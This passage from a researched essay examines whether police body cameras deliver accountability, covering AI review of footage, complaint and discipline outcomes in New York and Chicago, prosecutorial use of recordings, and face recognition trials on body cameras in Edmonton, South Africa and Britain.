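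A smaller share of the software's flags would be correct in a pool with fewer hidden stops. Retired judges who reviewed a broader sample of low-level encounters found an unreported stop in only 3% of them. If the software flagged the same proportions of real stops and ordinary conversations there, only about 7% of its flags would be correct, down from 36%. Reviewers could raise that figure by watching only the highest-ranked videos. The researchers write in Vital City, a New York policy journal, that watching the top 1% would probably uncover thousands of undocumented stops a month. One per cent of New York's videos is about 3,900 a month, so their estimate requires at least half of those videos to show an undocumented stop.

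Transcripts can also show how a whole department behaves, even when the software is unreliable about a particular encounter. The team examined 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers had documented asking for consent to a search. The word "consent" appeared in the transcripts of 12.7% of these stops, and "search" in 46%. Even with a generous allowance for transcription errors, the researchers estimate that "consent" was not said in at least three-quarters of the encounters. Officers more often asked whether they could "check" something, or whether the person would "mind". A person who answers "no" to "do you mind?" may mean to refuse the search, but the officer may take it as permission. No individual complaint would have revealed this pattern, because each person heard only one request.

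The software also rated low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic people as 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to be stops than comparable encounters with others. Among stops that officers had mislabelled as casual encounters, the estimated chance that the stop broke the rules was 16% to 26% higher for Black and Hispanic people. Properly documented stops showed little or no gap. This pattern suggests that supervisors are least likely to check the worst encounters. The evidence is not conclusive, because speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others, and the software often confuses civilians with officers. The researchers built a separate model to identify the officer's speech, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

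### Why most flags for rare misconduct are false

Unreported stops are common enough for a fairly weak model to find many of them, but serious misconduct is much rarer. Suppose a department has 100,000 clips, 100 of which show misconduct, and its software detects 80% of the misconduct but wrongly flags 5% of the other clips. It would flag 80 clips that show misconduct and 4,995 that don't. Only about one flag in 63 would be correct, although a reader might take 80% detection and 5% false alarms to mean that most flags are right.

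The software is still useful. A reviewer who watched all 5,075 flagged clips would expect to find 80 cases of misconduct, compared with five in the same number of clips picked at random. If the department has time to watch only 500 clips a year, it would expect to find about eight cases a year by picking from the flagged clips, and one every two years by picking at random. The chance that someone reviews a given act of misconduct rises from 0.5% to 8%, a sixteenfold increase in what had been the smallest factor in the deterrence product.

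Improving detection does little to make the flags more reliable. If the software caught 90 of the 100 bad clips, one flag in 57 would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would leave 580 flags, of which about one in seven would be correct. A department choosing between products should first ask for each one's false-alarm rate on the department's own routine footage. When that rate is high, a reviewer who has dismissed sixty flags in a row may dismiss the next one without watching it properly, and an officer whose file is full of mistaken flags has good reason to complain.

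A department that says it reviews all its footage will have no reason to watch the 20 bad clips that the software missed. Random audits are the obvious check, and the New York researchers recommend keeping them. They work well for common failings such as unreported stops, but they need to be very large to catch rare misconduct. Only 20 of the 94,925 clips that the software did not flag were bad, so a random sample of 1,000 of those clips would usually contain no bad ones, and the auditors might conclude that the software had missed nothing.

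### What models see in the video

Software that analyses the video might catch silent acts that transcripts miss. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania built EgoPolice, a test of this, from 185 hours of public footage from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students marked clips in which an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers asked twelve general-purpose AI models what was happening in the clips. The best were right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips and the worst 11%, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. The team did not test the specialised products that police buy, and the models it used, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old.

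*From Weapons to Events* tested newer AI models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 27 recordings from British police. The best system combined several models. It scored 63 out of 100 for detecting events, on a measure that counts both missed and invented events against it. The recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Every system took less than 39 seconds to process a minute of video, so speed is no longer the obstacle. This was a pilot with 118 minutes of footage, most of it showing serious incidents and published by news outlets. Two other AI models drafted the reference answers before people corrected them, and the correctors may have overlooked events that the drafts had missed.

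AI review can pick up more detail when a model goes back to a clip with specific questions. In *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a project by a Massachusetts university and Axon, a model summarised a clip, generated questions about details the summary lacked, and then watched the clip again to answer them. In one example, the first summary of a chase and struggle mentioned a single officer. On the second viewing, the model found signs that several officers were there, which an investigator would want to know when judging whether the force was necessary.

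These researchers needed footage that agencies had made public. Gupta and colleagues used 40 recordings that Chicago's police watchdog had published. Published footage mostly shows shootings, chases and fights, while an AI reviewer in a real department would mostly process footage of traffic stops and officers waiting around. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these tests how many false alarms a product would raise in routine use. A department could find out by letting independent researchers test the product on a random sample of its archive.

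*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) ran a small open model on 1,000 recordings from an archive of more than 90,000 held by police in Rochester, New York, using the agency's own rules for handling footage. Two trained people then independently judged the same 500 half-minute clips without seeing the model's ratings. One thought 278 were worth reviewing and the other 59. Of those 59, 56 were also among the 278, so the difference came mostly from the first reviewer's much lower threshold. They disagreed most about clips of officers interacting with members of the public, where most misconduct would occur.

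The software ranked clips well. The first reviewer had marked 60% of the 25 clips the software rated most unusual as high priority, compared with 18% of all 500. But it was bad at deciding which clips to skip. A supervisor who ignored every clip in its "Boring" category would have missed 42 of that reviewer's 90 high-priority clips. The two reviewers also disagreed with each other, so no software could be right for both. Someone has to decide how bad an encounter must look before a human checks it, and a department that sets this threshold is deciding how much scrutiny its officers get.

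### Officers who play to the score

Officers soon learn what the software rewards. Truleo gives credit for professionalism when an officer uses more than 25 words to explain something, Adams told NPR (NHPR, *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*). "I stopped you because you were speeding" is a clear explanation, but at seven words it would not qualify. Some officers told the researchers that they were deliberately speaking to meet the software's criteria. White also found that officers in Arizona knew what to say to get the email of praise.

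Adams asks whether it matters if an officer has had no change of heart. It may not matter to the driver. Researchers at Stanford analysed nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland and found that stops more often escalated when officers opened with orders instead of reasons. If that relationship is causal, drivers benefit from hearing a reason whatever the officer's motive for giving it. Some of the New York measures would improve policing even if officers gamed them. An officer who tells people they are free to go only to make an encounter look less like a stop still gives them information they need.

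Other measures reward the wrong thing. Truleo's scoring counts both formality and questions towards professionalism, so it favours "Sir, do you mind if I check your bag?" Voigt's team criticised this kind of request because people may not realise that they can refuse. A courteous officer can therefore score highly for a search that a judge would rule unlawful.

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), by the economist Andrea Prat, describes a deeper version of this problem. In Prat's model, an agent wants to look competent and has private information about what the situation calls for. If the person judging the agent sees the action but not its result, the agent has a reason to ignore that information and do what a competent agent would usually do.

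As an invented example, suppose seven in ten angry people calm down when an officer explains things at length, and the other three calm down only when the officer steps back and says little. Half the officers are able and always read the person correctly, while the other half are weak and choose at random. Able officers then explain at length 70% of the time and weak ones 50%. A supervisor who sees only the action will estimate a 58% chance that the officer is able after a long explanation and a 38% chance after the officer steps back. An able officer who sees that a person needs space therefore has a reason to keep talking. If every officer explains at length, three in ten angry people get the wrong treatment, and the supervisor can no longer tell who is able.

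If the supervisor also sees whether the person calmed down, officers do best by choosing the right response. After a success, the chance that the officer is able rises to 67%, and only a weak officer fails. Prat's argument therefore gives reviewers a reason to look at words and also at results, including injuries, whether charges held up in court and what the person stopped thought of the encounter. Reviewers rarely have the last of these, and the TrustStat validation lists the lack of feedback from the people in the videos as a limitation.

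Conformity is harmful only where officers need to use judgement. Avoiding racial slurs takes none, so software that makes every officer avoid them is useful. But a department risks doing harm if it uses the same kind of score to grade how officers handle someone who is frightened or mentally ill, where they do need judgement.

### Who sees the scores

Truleo's results go to the officers and their superiors. Nishant Joshi, the police chief in Alameda, told NPR that the software helps supervisors catch bad habits and lets him praise officers who stay calm while people swear at them. The civilian in the encounter can't see the rating or attach it to a complaint. Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) evaluated Truleo from a civil-liberties standpoint in *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*. They doubt that it will reach its potential while the police alone control the data. They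 propose treating footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public, with access for research and oversight, and want elected bodies to approve such software before departments use it. They also warn that police increasingly treat body cameras as an investigative tool, and software that makes footage searchable for supervisors could also help find suspects.

Who has access to the footage affects which questions get asked. Police supervisors using Truleo learn which officers swear, while a court's researchers in New York learned that officers across a whole department rarely ask clearly for consent to a search. The researchers could study this because a judge had approved the project. Even so, the department's data rules required transcribers to work inside Axon's website, and several declined the job because they found this too awkward.

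Outsiders could also check the reviewers. When an officer corrects the software's output, the Rochester system keeps the original and records the correction in a log that shows any later tampering. An auditor with the log could see whether officers had been marking flagged clips as harmless. But the department holds the log, so the public benefits only if someone independent can get it.

Officers have objected to AI review when they weren't told about it. Seattle's police union learned from news reports in early 2023 that the department was trying Truleo. "They were indeed spying on us," said the union's president, Mike Solan, who wanted the department to negotiate over the software as part of the union contract. The department cancelled its Truleo contract, although a department director had been quoted in Police Magazine as eager to continue. The city council later set aside $250,000 for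 the software, but by September 2024 the department had not resumed using it. Some officers in Adams's trials, by contrast, liked being judged by a machine because they thought it was impartial.

Aurora also stopped using AI review when its one-year, $250,000 contract ended in March 2024 and the city chose not to renew it. The reason is unclear, but it can't have been disappointment with the trial's published results, which were favourable and came out months later. The consent decree evidently didn't oblige the city to keep the software. Police leaders who buy AI review voluntarily can also drop it, even when it starts to find things they would prefer not to know.

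## What happens after misconduct is recorded

The fourth premise is that officers face consequences when their misconduct comes to light. A recording can support a complaint, a departmental penalty, a civil suit or a criminal charge, and different people control each.

A complaint about police conduct at a 2020 protest in New York shows how the process starts. Nahra (2025) recounts in the *Columbia Law Review* that one person there said of the officers, "They smashed my face on the ground." Three days later, someone complained online to the Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), the city agency that investigates complaints against the police. Its investigators watched phone and body camera footage and interviewed officers, witnesses and victims. About thirteen months after the complaint, they substantiated most of the claims, meaning they found that the conduct had happened and had broken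 police rules. The board recommended penalties but could not impose them, because only the police commissioner can do that.

### What footage changes in a complaint

Without a recording, an investigation often comes down to the officer's word against the complainant's. In Chicago, investigators upheld only 2.1% of the 111,698 civilian complaints made between 2000 and mid-2015. Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues (2021), in *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, measured how much cameras changed the outcomes of complaints. The city gave cameras to patrol officers one district at a time between June 2016 and December 2017, so the researchers could compare districts that had cameras with districts that did not yet have them.

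A Chicago study of police cameras analysed 2,117 complaints from 2013 to 2020 that had reached a finding. Investigators mark a complaint "sustained" if the evidence shows misconduct and "not sustained" if the evidence can't settle what happened. They can also find that the event never took place, or that it did but broke no rule. Cameras raised the share of sustained complaints by 9.9 percentage points, from 15.4% to about a quarter. The share marked "not sustained" also fell, but the change was significant only in some later quarters and not on average. The shares of the other two findings did not change detectably. The footage mainly helped investigators uphold complaints, although many officers expect it to clear them of false accusations.

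A drop in weak complaints could explain only part of the rise in the share of complaints sustained. If complaints fell by a sixth, as in the pooled trials, and investigators would have rejected all those no longer filed, the share would go from 15.4% to 18.5%, about three points of the ten-point rise.

Footage also narrowed a racial gap in unsettled complaints. Before cameras, investigators could not settle 53% of Black complainants' cases and 38% of white complainants' cases. Afterwards, the figures were 18% and 16%. But white complainants were still more likely to have a complaint sustained (45% against 31%).

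The design has two weaknesses. Every district had cameras after December 2017, so the last three years of data have no comparison districts. The researchers also knew only whether a district had cameras, not whether a camera had recorded the incident. They describe the result as more disciplinary action, but they counted sustained complaints, not penalties. A sustained complaint in Chicago can end in anything from a note of the violation to dismissal.

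New York's figures are consistent with Chicago's, though they come from simple comparisons. In the ten years before most officers had cameras, the CCRB closed 52% of cases because it could not determine the facts, compared with 22% in 2024, Newsday reports. Audio matters as much as video when the complaint is about what an officer said. The CCRB (2020) upheld 56% of discourtesy allegations with body camera footage and 19% without it.

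### From a finding to a penalty

New York also shows that a misconduct finding can have little effect on discipline. In 2024 the police commissioner imposed the penalty recommended by the Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), or a harsher one, in only 30% of cases, a record low. In 2025 the figure was 84%, according to the CCRB's *Annual Report 2025*. Cameras can't explain the increase, because they had been standard issue for years.

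State law generally requires disciplinary proceedings to begin within 18 months of an incident. In 2024 the department dropped 890 cases because, it said, the board's recommendations had arrived too close to that deadline, though some had arrived with more than 60 days left. Commissioner Jessica Tisch ended the practice in the second quarter of 2025. In cases where the board had not sought formal charges, the share of officers who received any discipline rose from 27% to 86%. That more than tripled the "punished" factor in the deterrence product, whereas cameras in Chicago multiplied the share of complaints that were sustained by about 1.6.

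Discipline can be mild. The board scores each act of misconduct in penalty days, using the department's guidelines. An officer whose total is below one day gets training, and one with a total of one to five days can lose at most five vacation days. Only a total of eleven days or more leads to formal charges and a possible trial inside the department.

Williams and colleagues warn that cameras may change little if departments do not hold officers accountable for what the cameras record. New York is a rough test of this, because penalties there became far more likely within a few months. Complaints still stayed above 5,500 in 2025, as they had in the previous two years. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because officers may take longer to notice the change and people may complain more readily when they see that complaining works.

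Other cities have the same gap between findings and penalties. In September 2026, Buffalo council members were asking why eight officers with sustained misconduct charges had received no penalty (Ja'ciel, 2026, *Buffalo police oversight panel questions bodycam gaps, lack of discipline*). In New York, the police department excused officers for acting in "good faith" even after independent investigators had confirmed misconduct in street stops, according to a report on discipline cited by the Legal Defense Fund (2025), a civil rights group.

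### Civil suits and criminal charges against officers

A civil suit doesn't need the department's approval, but American officers have qualified immunity, which blocks many suits unless the officer broke clearly established law. When a plaintiff wins, the city usually pays, so the officer may lose nothing. Video can also defeat a suit. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a deputy rammed a driver's car during a chase, leaving him paralysed, and the driver sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the deputy, largely because dashboard video contradicted the driver's account of the chase.

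Prosecutors rarely charge officers. NOISE Omaha's *New Bodycam Research* (2020) cites a count by the Police Integrity Research Group, which found that 98 non-federal officers were arrested for fatal on-duty shootings between 2005 and 2019. Police killed 900 to 1,000 people a year over roughly the same period, so there was about one such arrest for every 140 deaths. Many of those killings were lawful. Most of the period came before cameras were common, so the count doesn't show whether footage makes charges more likely.

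### Footage against citizens

Prosecutors use body camera footage mostly against the people officers arrest. For *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts* (2016), Merola, Lum and colleagues surveyed 1,005 state prosecutors' offices and received 321 replies. Of the offices in places with cameras, 92.6% had used footage to prosecute a private citizen and 8.3% had used it to prosecute an officer.

The researchers caution that these percentages are not directly comparable, because prosecutors charge far more citizens than officers. An office that prosecutes 2,000 citizens a year and one officer a decade would almost certainly have used footage against a citizen and probably not against an officer, even if it treated both alike. A fairer test would compare how often prosecutors bring charges when footage shows an apparent crime by an officer and when it shows one by a citizen, but the survey did not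 ask this. It does show that prosecuting citizens is the routine use of footage, and 62.7% of lead prosecutors expected footage to help the prosecution more than the defence.

It is less clear whether footage leads to more convictions. Researchers pooled twelve experiments and quasi-experiments and found no significant average effect on any court outcome. The domestic violence studies were an exception, with large effects on most outcomes. For example, Morrow, Katz and Choate (2016) found that partner-violence cases in Phoenix more often led to arrests and charges when there was footage. Footage may matter more in domestic violence cases because victims are often afraid to testify and few other people see the violence. But most of these studies did not assign cameras at random, so the type of crime may not explain the larger effects.

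In the Western Australian trial, which assigned cameras at random, Clare and colleagues found 76.3 convictions per 100 offences both on days with cameras and on days without them. Guilty pleas were about as common on both, at 65.3 and 63.9 per 100 offences respectively, though people tended to plead sooner when there was footage.

Officers laid more charges on camera days, 139.2 per thousand jobs compared with 125.5 on days without cameras, so cameras may have increased convictions even if the conviction rate stayed the same. If 76.3% of charges ended in conviction on both kinds of day, there would be about 106 convictions per thousand jobs with cameras and 96 without. A British randomised trial published by the College of Policing also suggested that cameras can raise the share of solved crimes that end in a charge.

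The newest large study, *The prosecutor's cut* (Petersen, Galvin and colleagues, 2026), compared nearly 30,000 Baltimore cases with and without footage, after weighting them to make the two groups similar. Footage affected how often prosecutors dropped cases and how often defendants pleaded guilty, and it shortened cases. The effects were strongest in burglaries, domestic cases, crimes against officers and arrests for offences that officers had witnessed, according to the American Society of Criminology's *Evidence From Body-Worn Cameras Has Significant Effects On Prosecutorial Decision Making, Outcomes* (2026). The researchers knew that footage existed, but not whether a prosecutor had watched it.

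### Why the same recording can favour the prosecution

Police and prosecutors choose what to look for in footage. An officer usually decides when to record, and the police then give the footage to a prosecutor as evidence against someone they have arrested. The prosecutor watches it to see whether it supports the charge. Nobody at that stage has the job of looking for offences by the officer, and a prosecutor who notices one will still have to work with the same police force on the next case.

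The order in which people see the footage also matters. Prosecutors in North Carolina said that they watch it before plea negotiations, and that defence lawyers receive it during discovery, when each side must share evidence. A defendant therefore gets the recording after the police have written their account and the prosecutor has chosen a charge. Someone whom officers hurt but never charged has no criminal case, so they can't get the footage through criminal discovery.

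Camera position can also change how people judge an officer. A body camera often shows little of its wearer. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*, ran eight experiments on this. In one, 250 people watched real police incidents, including two shootings, filmed by either a body camera or a dashboard camera. Those who saw body camera footage thought the officers had acted less intentionally, blamed them less and recommended lighter punishment.

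The researchers tested whether viewers of body camera footage take the wearer's side. Asking people to adopt the officer's perspective did not change the gap, and neither did telling them that an innocent person had been hurt. The researchers also tested whether people judge intent partly by watching a body move. They filmed obviously deliberate acts, such as kicking over a bin. Viewers rated intent at 4.97 on a seven-point scale when the body camera showed nothing of the wearer. When the wearer's arms or feet were visible, the rating was 6.46, almost the same as with a dashboard camera. Adding the wearer's name and photograph made no real difference.

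In the last experiment, 203 Illinois residents read a police report about a driver who was startled by an officer knocking on the car window, accelerated and crashed. Some also watched the body camera video, some the dashboard video, and some no video. In the body camera group, 53% favored charging the officer with battery, compared with 69% of the dashboard group and 76% of those who only read the report. The results for assault and aggravated battery followed the same order.

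Judgments of intent can't fully explain this result. People who read only the report thought the officer had acted least intentionally, yet they were the most willing to indict, and the researchers could not say why. The participants also decided alone, whereas real grand jurors deliberate together. *Look there! The effect of perspective, attention, and instructions*, by a second team, also reports that camera angle affects judgments of intent, so that finding is more secure. Investigators could reduce the bias by also watching a bystander's video, which shows the officer from outside as a dashboard camera does.

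### When footage helps the defendant

Defenders of cameras reply that footage also protects people from wrongful charges. The best evidence for this is Harrington and Shaffer's *Learning About Police Bias* (2026), which compares North Carolina police departments that adopted cameras early with those that adopted them later. The difference in timing was mainly due to funding. Cameras reduced the rate at which Black people were behind bars after a conviction by 10.5%, while the rate for white people did not change significantly. Only about a sixth of the narrowing in the racial gap came from changes in arrests. Most came from later decisions on charges, dismissals and sentences.

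Interviews with fourteen prosecutors and three judges suggest how this happens. One prosecutor recalled an officer who had justified a stop by describing "furtive movements", although the video showed the man just sitting there. A judge recalled footage in which a car that had supposedly been weaving was following a bend in the road. Prosecutors who had worked with footage longer also trusted police reports less in general. Harrington and Shaffer estimate that this learning accounts for about a quarter of the reduction in racial disparities.

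The study measured incarceration rather than innocence, so some of the people who benefited may have been guilty of something less serious than the report claimed. Similarly, courts in Tempe, Arizona, were less likely to find misdemeanour defendants guilty of traffic offences and offences against other people when officers had recorded the incident, though cases with footage may have differed in other respects.

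These outcomes protect defendants but do little to the officers. One North Carolina prosecutor said that after seeing that an officer had no legal grounds for a stop, he "fills out a dismissal and is done with it". Another offers defendants a deal with a shorter sentence if the footage shows that officers beat them, and the officers may never hear about it. A dropped case can embarrass an officer, and some prosecutors tell officers to write more honest reports because the video will come out. But losing a conviction is only a weak form of the consequence that the fourth premise requires for the person responsible.

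### Whether outside oversight raises the rate of consequences

One proposed remedy is to let civilian investigators search the police footage themselves. Chicago's oversight agency can already do this through the online system where the police store recordings, although its investigators may need police help to find the right file. The rise in sustained complaints there happened partly under this arrangement. But direct access may not explain the rise, because undetermined cases in New York fell by more than half even though the board there has to ask the police for footage.

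Direct access may help most by saving time. By July 2019 the New York department was taking about 40 business days to answer the board's requests, twice as long as at the end of 2018, and had a backlog of nearly 800. A later agreement set deadlines. Delays matter because of the 18-month limit. In 2025 the board upheld allegations against 1,757 officers, and it closed the complaints against 1,109 of them within 60 days of the limit. Staffing and the volume of footage are also part of the problem, along with slow delivery of footage. Newsday reports that the board had 235 staff when it said it needed 376, and that it collected more than 7,500 hours of footage in 2024.

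New York's City Council voted in December 2025 to give the board direct access to unsealed footage, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid Lauds City Council for Passage of Bill* (2025). The mayor vetoed the bill, and in January 2026 the council reportedly decided not to override the veto. The police had argued that no similar law existed in the country and that the legal obstacles could take years to resolve, according to a press report reposted by the police union, NYC PBA. But Reinvent Albany's *Int. 1451-2025, Granting CCRB Direct Access to NYPD Body-Worn Camera (BWC) Footage* (2026), a letter from groups supporting the bill, lists Chicago and Denver among the cities that already allow direct access.

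The word "unsealed" would have limited the bill, because New York seals the records of many cases that end without a conviction, including cases in which an officer had no grounds for the arrest. The CCRB (2025) told the council that it would need an exemption from the sealing laws, as well as more resources, to get the full benefit. Detroit's police oversight board, meanwhile, is losing access to evidence it needs, according to *Is Detroit's police oversight board losing its power?* (Vincent and Corey, 2026).

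New York's police dropped 890 cases in 2024. Direct access would not have stopped them from dropping most of these, because the board had already investigated and upheld the cases. Court supervision did not stop them either, because the federal monitor of the city's street stops does not control discipline. Consent decrees can go further, and a judge could order a department to meet deadlines for punishing misconduct. No study reviewed here compares discipline in departments with and without such decrees, so their effect on how often misconduct is punished is unknown.

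Since 2019 New York's charter has also required the commissioner to explain in writing any penalty lighter than the board recommended. The record low came five years later, so this requirement was evidently not enough. State lawmakers could instead pause the 18-month deadline while the board waits for footage and again once it sends its recommendation, so the department could no longer avoid a case by letting the deadline pass.

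## Police cameras used to watch the public

The fifth premise fails if cameras increase police power over the public more than they limit it. Body cameras mostly film the public, so as software gets better at analyzing the footage, it mainly gets better at identifying the people officers meet.

Alberta, Canada, required all its police forces to adopt body cameras in 2023. The government called this a transparency measure that would also produce better evidence and settle complaints faster. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, the provincial capital, began using the cameras to look for people on a watchlist, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, as saying this would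 turn an accountability tool into "a tool for mass surveillance of members of the public".

### Live cameras and the control room

Older cameras hold their video until the officer docks them, so nobody else can use it during the shift. A live-connected camera has a mobile data link, so while it records, it can send video and the officer's location to a control room. Staff there watch the stream and decide whether to send help or pass on information.

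Axon, the main American supplier of body cameras, announced a new model on 24 October 2026 with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier ones. Axon (2026) describes a feature, Escalation Detection, that looks for signs of conflict while the camera records and sends an alert to Fusus, the company's control-room software. A person then watches the livestream and decides what to do. The Pro version of the camera has an extra lens for reading driving licences, so an officer can check for warrants without walking back to the car. Axon has not yet said when the camera or the alerts will go on sale.

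Escalation Detection could protect the public as well as the officer, since a supervisor alerted to a worsening argument can tell the officer to step back. But the alert goes only to the police. If departments kept each alert with its recording and let civilian investigators search the alerts, the investigators would have a list of encounters worth checking. The licence reader has no such second use, and it speeds up the database check that already gave the officer the advantage in Schneier's traffic stop.

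Police can quickly add functions to a camera once officers are wearing it. In June 2026, 40 officers in Winnipeg, Canada, began a six-month trial of body cameras, with the force citing accountability and evidence as its reasons. By late August, the force was adding an AI tool that translates more than 50 languages, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *AI translator coming to Winnipeg police body cams* (2026). Translation mostly helps the person the officer has stopped, but other additions may not, so it makes sense to judge each one separately instead of approving the cameras and all later additions at once.

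### How a body camera recognises a face

Live face recognition on a body camera finds the faces in each frame and usually discards those that are too small, dark or blurred. The software then compares each remaining face's template, a string of numbers representing the face, with the templates of people on a watchlist. If a pair scores above the alert threshold, the software reports a possible match, and a person compares the two pictures before anyone acts.

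Face recognition is harder with a camera on an officer's chest than at an airport gate, because the camera moves, films faces from below and relies on whatever light is available. Someone who talks to an officer for ten minutes also appears in thousands of frames, which gives the software many chances to get a clear picture but also to make a wrong match. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect all face recognition systems and can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

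### Axon's change of position

In 2019 Axon's AI ethics board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on police cameras. It said the technology should first at least work equally well across races and genders, and that communities should decide whether to use it through an open, democratic process. Axon agreed to leave face recognition out of its cameras but continued to research it in the laboratory. In 2022 at least eight board members resigned over the company's plan for a drone armed with a Taser, including Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who had chaired the board. Axon put the drone on hold and now has a different advisory council.

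Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, says face recognition has since become "significantly more accurate". He describes the Edmonton trial as early field research, not a product launch, and says its lessons could inform later tests in the United States. Friedman wants Axon to publish the evaluations behind the accuracy claim, and objects that police and a vendor went ahead without debate by local legislators. More accurate software could meet the board's first condition but would not affect the second.

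Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says it could add face recognition to its cameras too but has "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. It has not ruled out doing so later.

### The Edmonton trial

About 50 officers took part, in daylight only. The main watchlist had 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape. A second had 724 people with at least one serious warrant, about a tenth of everyone listed. Matching ran whenever an officer switched the camera to active recording, which officers were supposed to do only for an investigation or a call, so it could cover a witness or a neighbour as well as the person the officer had come to see.

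The officers never learned of a match. The Western Standard reports that the software ran in "Silent Mode" and that specially trained staff checked possible matches afterwards. This was a sensible precaution, because nobody could be stopped over a false alert. It also limited what the trial could measure. Staff could count false alerts, but they could not easily count the listed people the software missed unless the police had arranged for volunteers with known faces to walk past. The trial also could not test the main argument for the technology, that warnings make officers safer, because no officer received one.

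Axon would not name the company that supplied the matching software, but Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identifies it as Corsight AI. The article also reports that a fault stopped all matching for a week. The police asked for three more weeks to make up for it. Essex Police in England had earlier paused their use of Corsight's software for further evaluation, after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

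The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, and a committee under the chief were due to review the results before deciding on further tests, according to a police statement published by Municipal InfoNet (2025). In April 2026 the commission's chair, Ben Henderson, was still expecting a report. Neither the force nor Axon appears to have published a match count or a false match rate since then, so the public still lacks the evidence the trial was meant to gather.

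The trial also began without agreement on whether it was legal. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the force's privacy assessment on the day the police announced the trial, which went live a day later. McLeod said the police needed her approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police said they only had to submit the assessment. Kate Robertson, a lawyer at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that the trial had no legal basis, but Henderson disputes this. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson calls the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme to have appeared in Canada.

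### Buying the capability first

In September 2026, South Africa's State Information Technology Agency invited bids to supply the national police with body and dashboard cameras for three years, with a deadline of 29 September (Vuza, *Supply and Maintenance of Cameras for SAPS*, 2026). The agency wants face recognition with both kinds of camera (Burt, *South Africa seeks facial recognition for police body, dashboard cameras*, 2026). It says the cameras will provide "visibility" at crime scenes, secure evidence for court, and supply live video that helps the police send the right resources (Guest, *Top ICT tenders*, 2026). It does not list checking officers' conduct as a purpose, though "visibility" might cover it.

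The South African Police Service's tender for AI body cameras with facial recognition sets no quantities, and no law governs the use it describes, according to *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition* (van Rooyen, 2026). Five days later, *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the country's Information Regulator considers the face recognition prohibited by default under the data protection act. A default prohibition leaves room for exceptions, so the plan may still go ahead. A few weeks earlier, Roux (2026), in *Body-worn cameras could police the police*, had argued that cameras could improve accountability in a force that has lost public confidence, and had asked who would govern them.

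British police forces bought body-worn cameras capable of live face recognition before deciding whether to use that feature. *Police across UK equipped with live facial recognition bodycams*, a 2023 investigation by Liberty Investigates, reported that thousands of officers had received them. Procurement papers in Leicestershire described face recognition as a key feature that "could be enabled" later. Elected officials have a natural chance to ask questions when a purchase needs approval, but switching on the feature later may need only a decision inside the force.

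### How many alerts would be false

Edmonton's officers got no alerts, but officers using a live system would, and the number of false ones depends on how many faces the cameras capture. Take 50 officers whose cameras each capture 200 different faces a day, 10,000 in all, and a watchlist of 7,000 people. Assume, as in the earlier watchlist example, one false match per million comparisons. Only the number of officers and the approximate length of the list come from Edmonton. The other figures are invented. A person who is not on the list then has about a 0.7% chance of causing an alert:

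false alerts = faces scanned × chance of a false match per face = 10,000 × 0.007 = 70 a day

The number of correct alerts depends on how many listed people officers encounter. The table assumes the software recognises 80% of them.

| Listed people among the 10,000 faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 56 | 70 | 44% |
| 20 | 16 | 70 | 19% |
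| 5 | 4 | 70 | 5% |

The first row shows what to expect if everyone on the list lived in a city of a million people and met the police as often as anyone else. People with violent records may meet the police more often, but some will be in prison or will have moved away.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts, but the software would miss more listed people. If it cut false matches to a tenth and lowered recognition from 80% to 60%, the middle row would have 12 correct alerts and 7 false ones, and the software would miss eight listed people instead of four. Shortening the list to the 700 or so people with serious warrants would also cut false alerts to about 7 a day. The share of alerts that are correct would hardly change, because officers would come across about a tenth as many listed people too. But the software would wrongly flag 63 fewer people every day, which is a good reason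 to keep the list short.

A careful human check can remove most of the remaining errors. In Edmonton, staff had time to make that check at the station. An officer in the street may have only a few seconds, a small picture and a warning that the person could be armed. If the match is wrong, that warning could lead the officer to treat an innocent person as a threat.

### Reports drafted from the camera's audio

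Police also use the recordings to write the official account of what happened. In 2024, Axon began selling Draft One, which drafts incident reports from body camera audio (Techdirt, *Axon Wants Its Body Cameras To Start Writing Officers’ Reports For Them*, 2024). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has said it could free up a quarter of an officer's time. The randomised studies of report-writing software found no such saving.

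In Heber City, Utah, drafting software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, according to posts collected in Techdirt's *body cameras*. Any officer would catch that error, but a believable one, such as attributing one man's words to another, is much easier to miss before signing. Automatic transcripts of New York's footage were especially bad at telling speakers apart.

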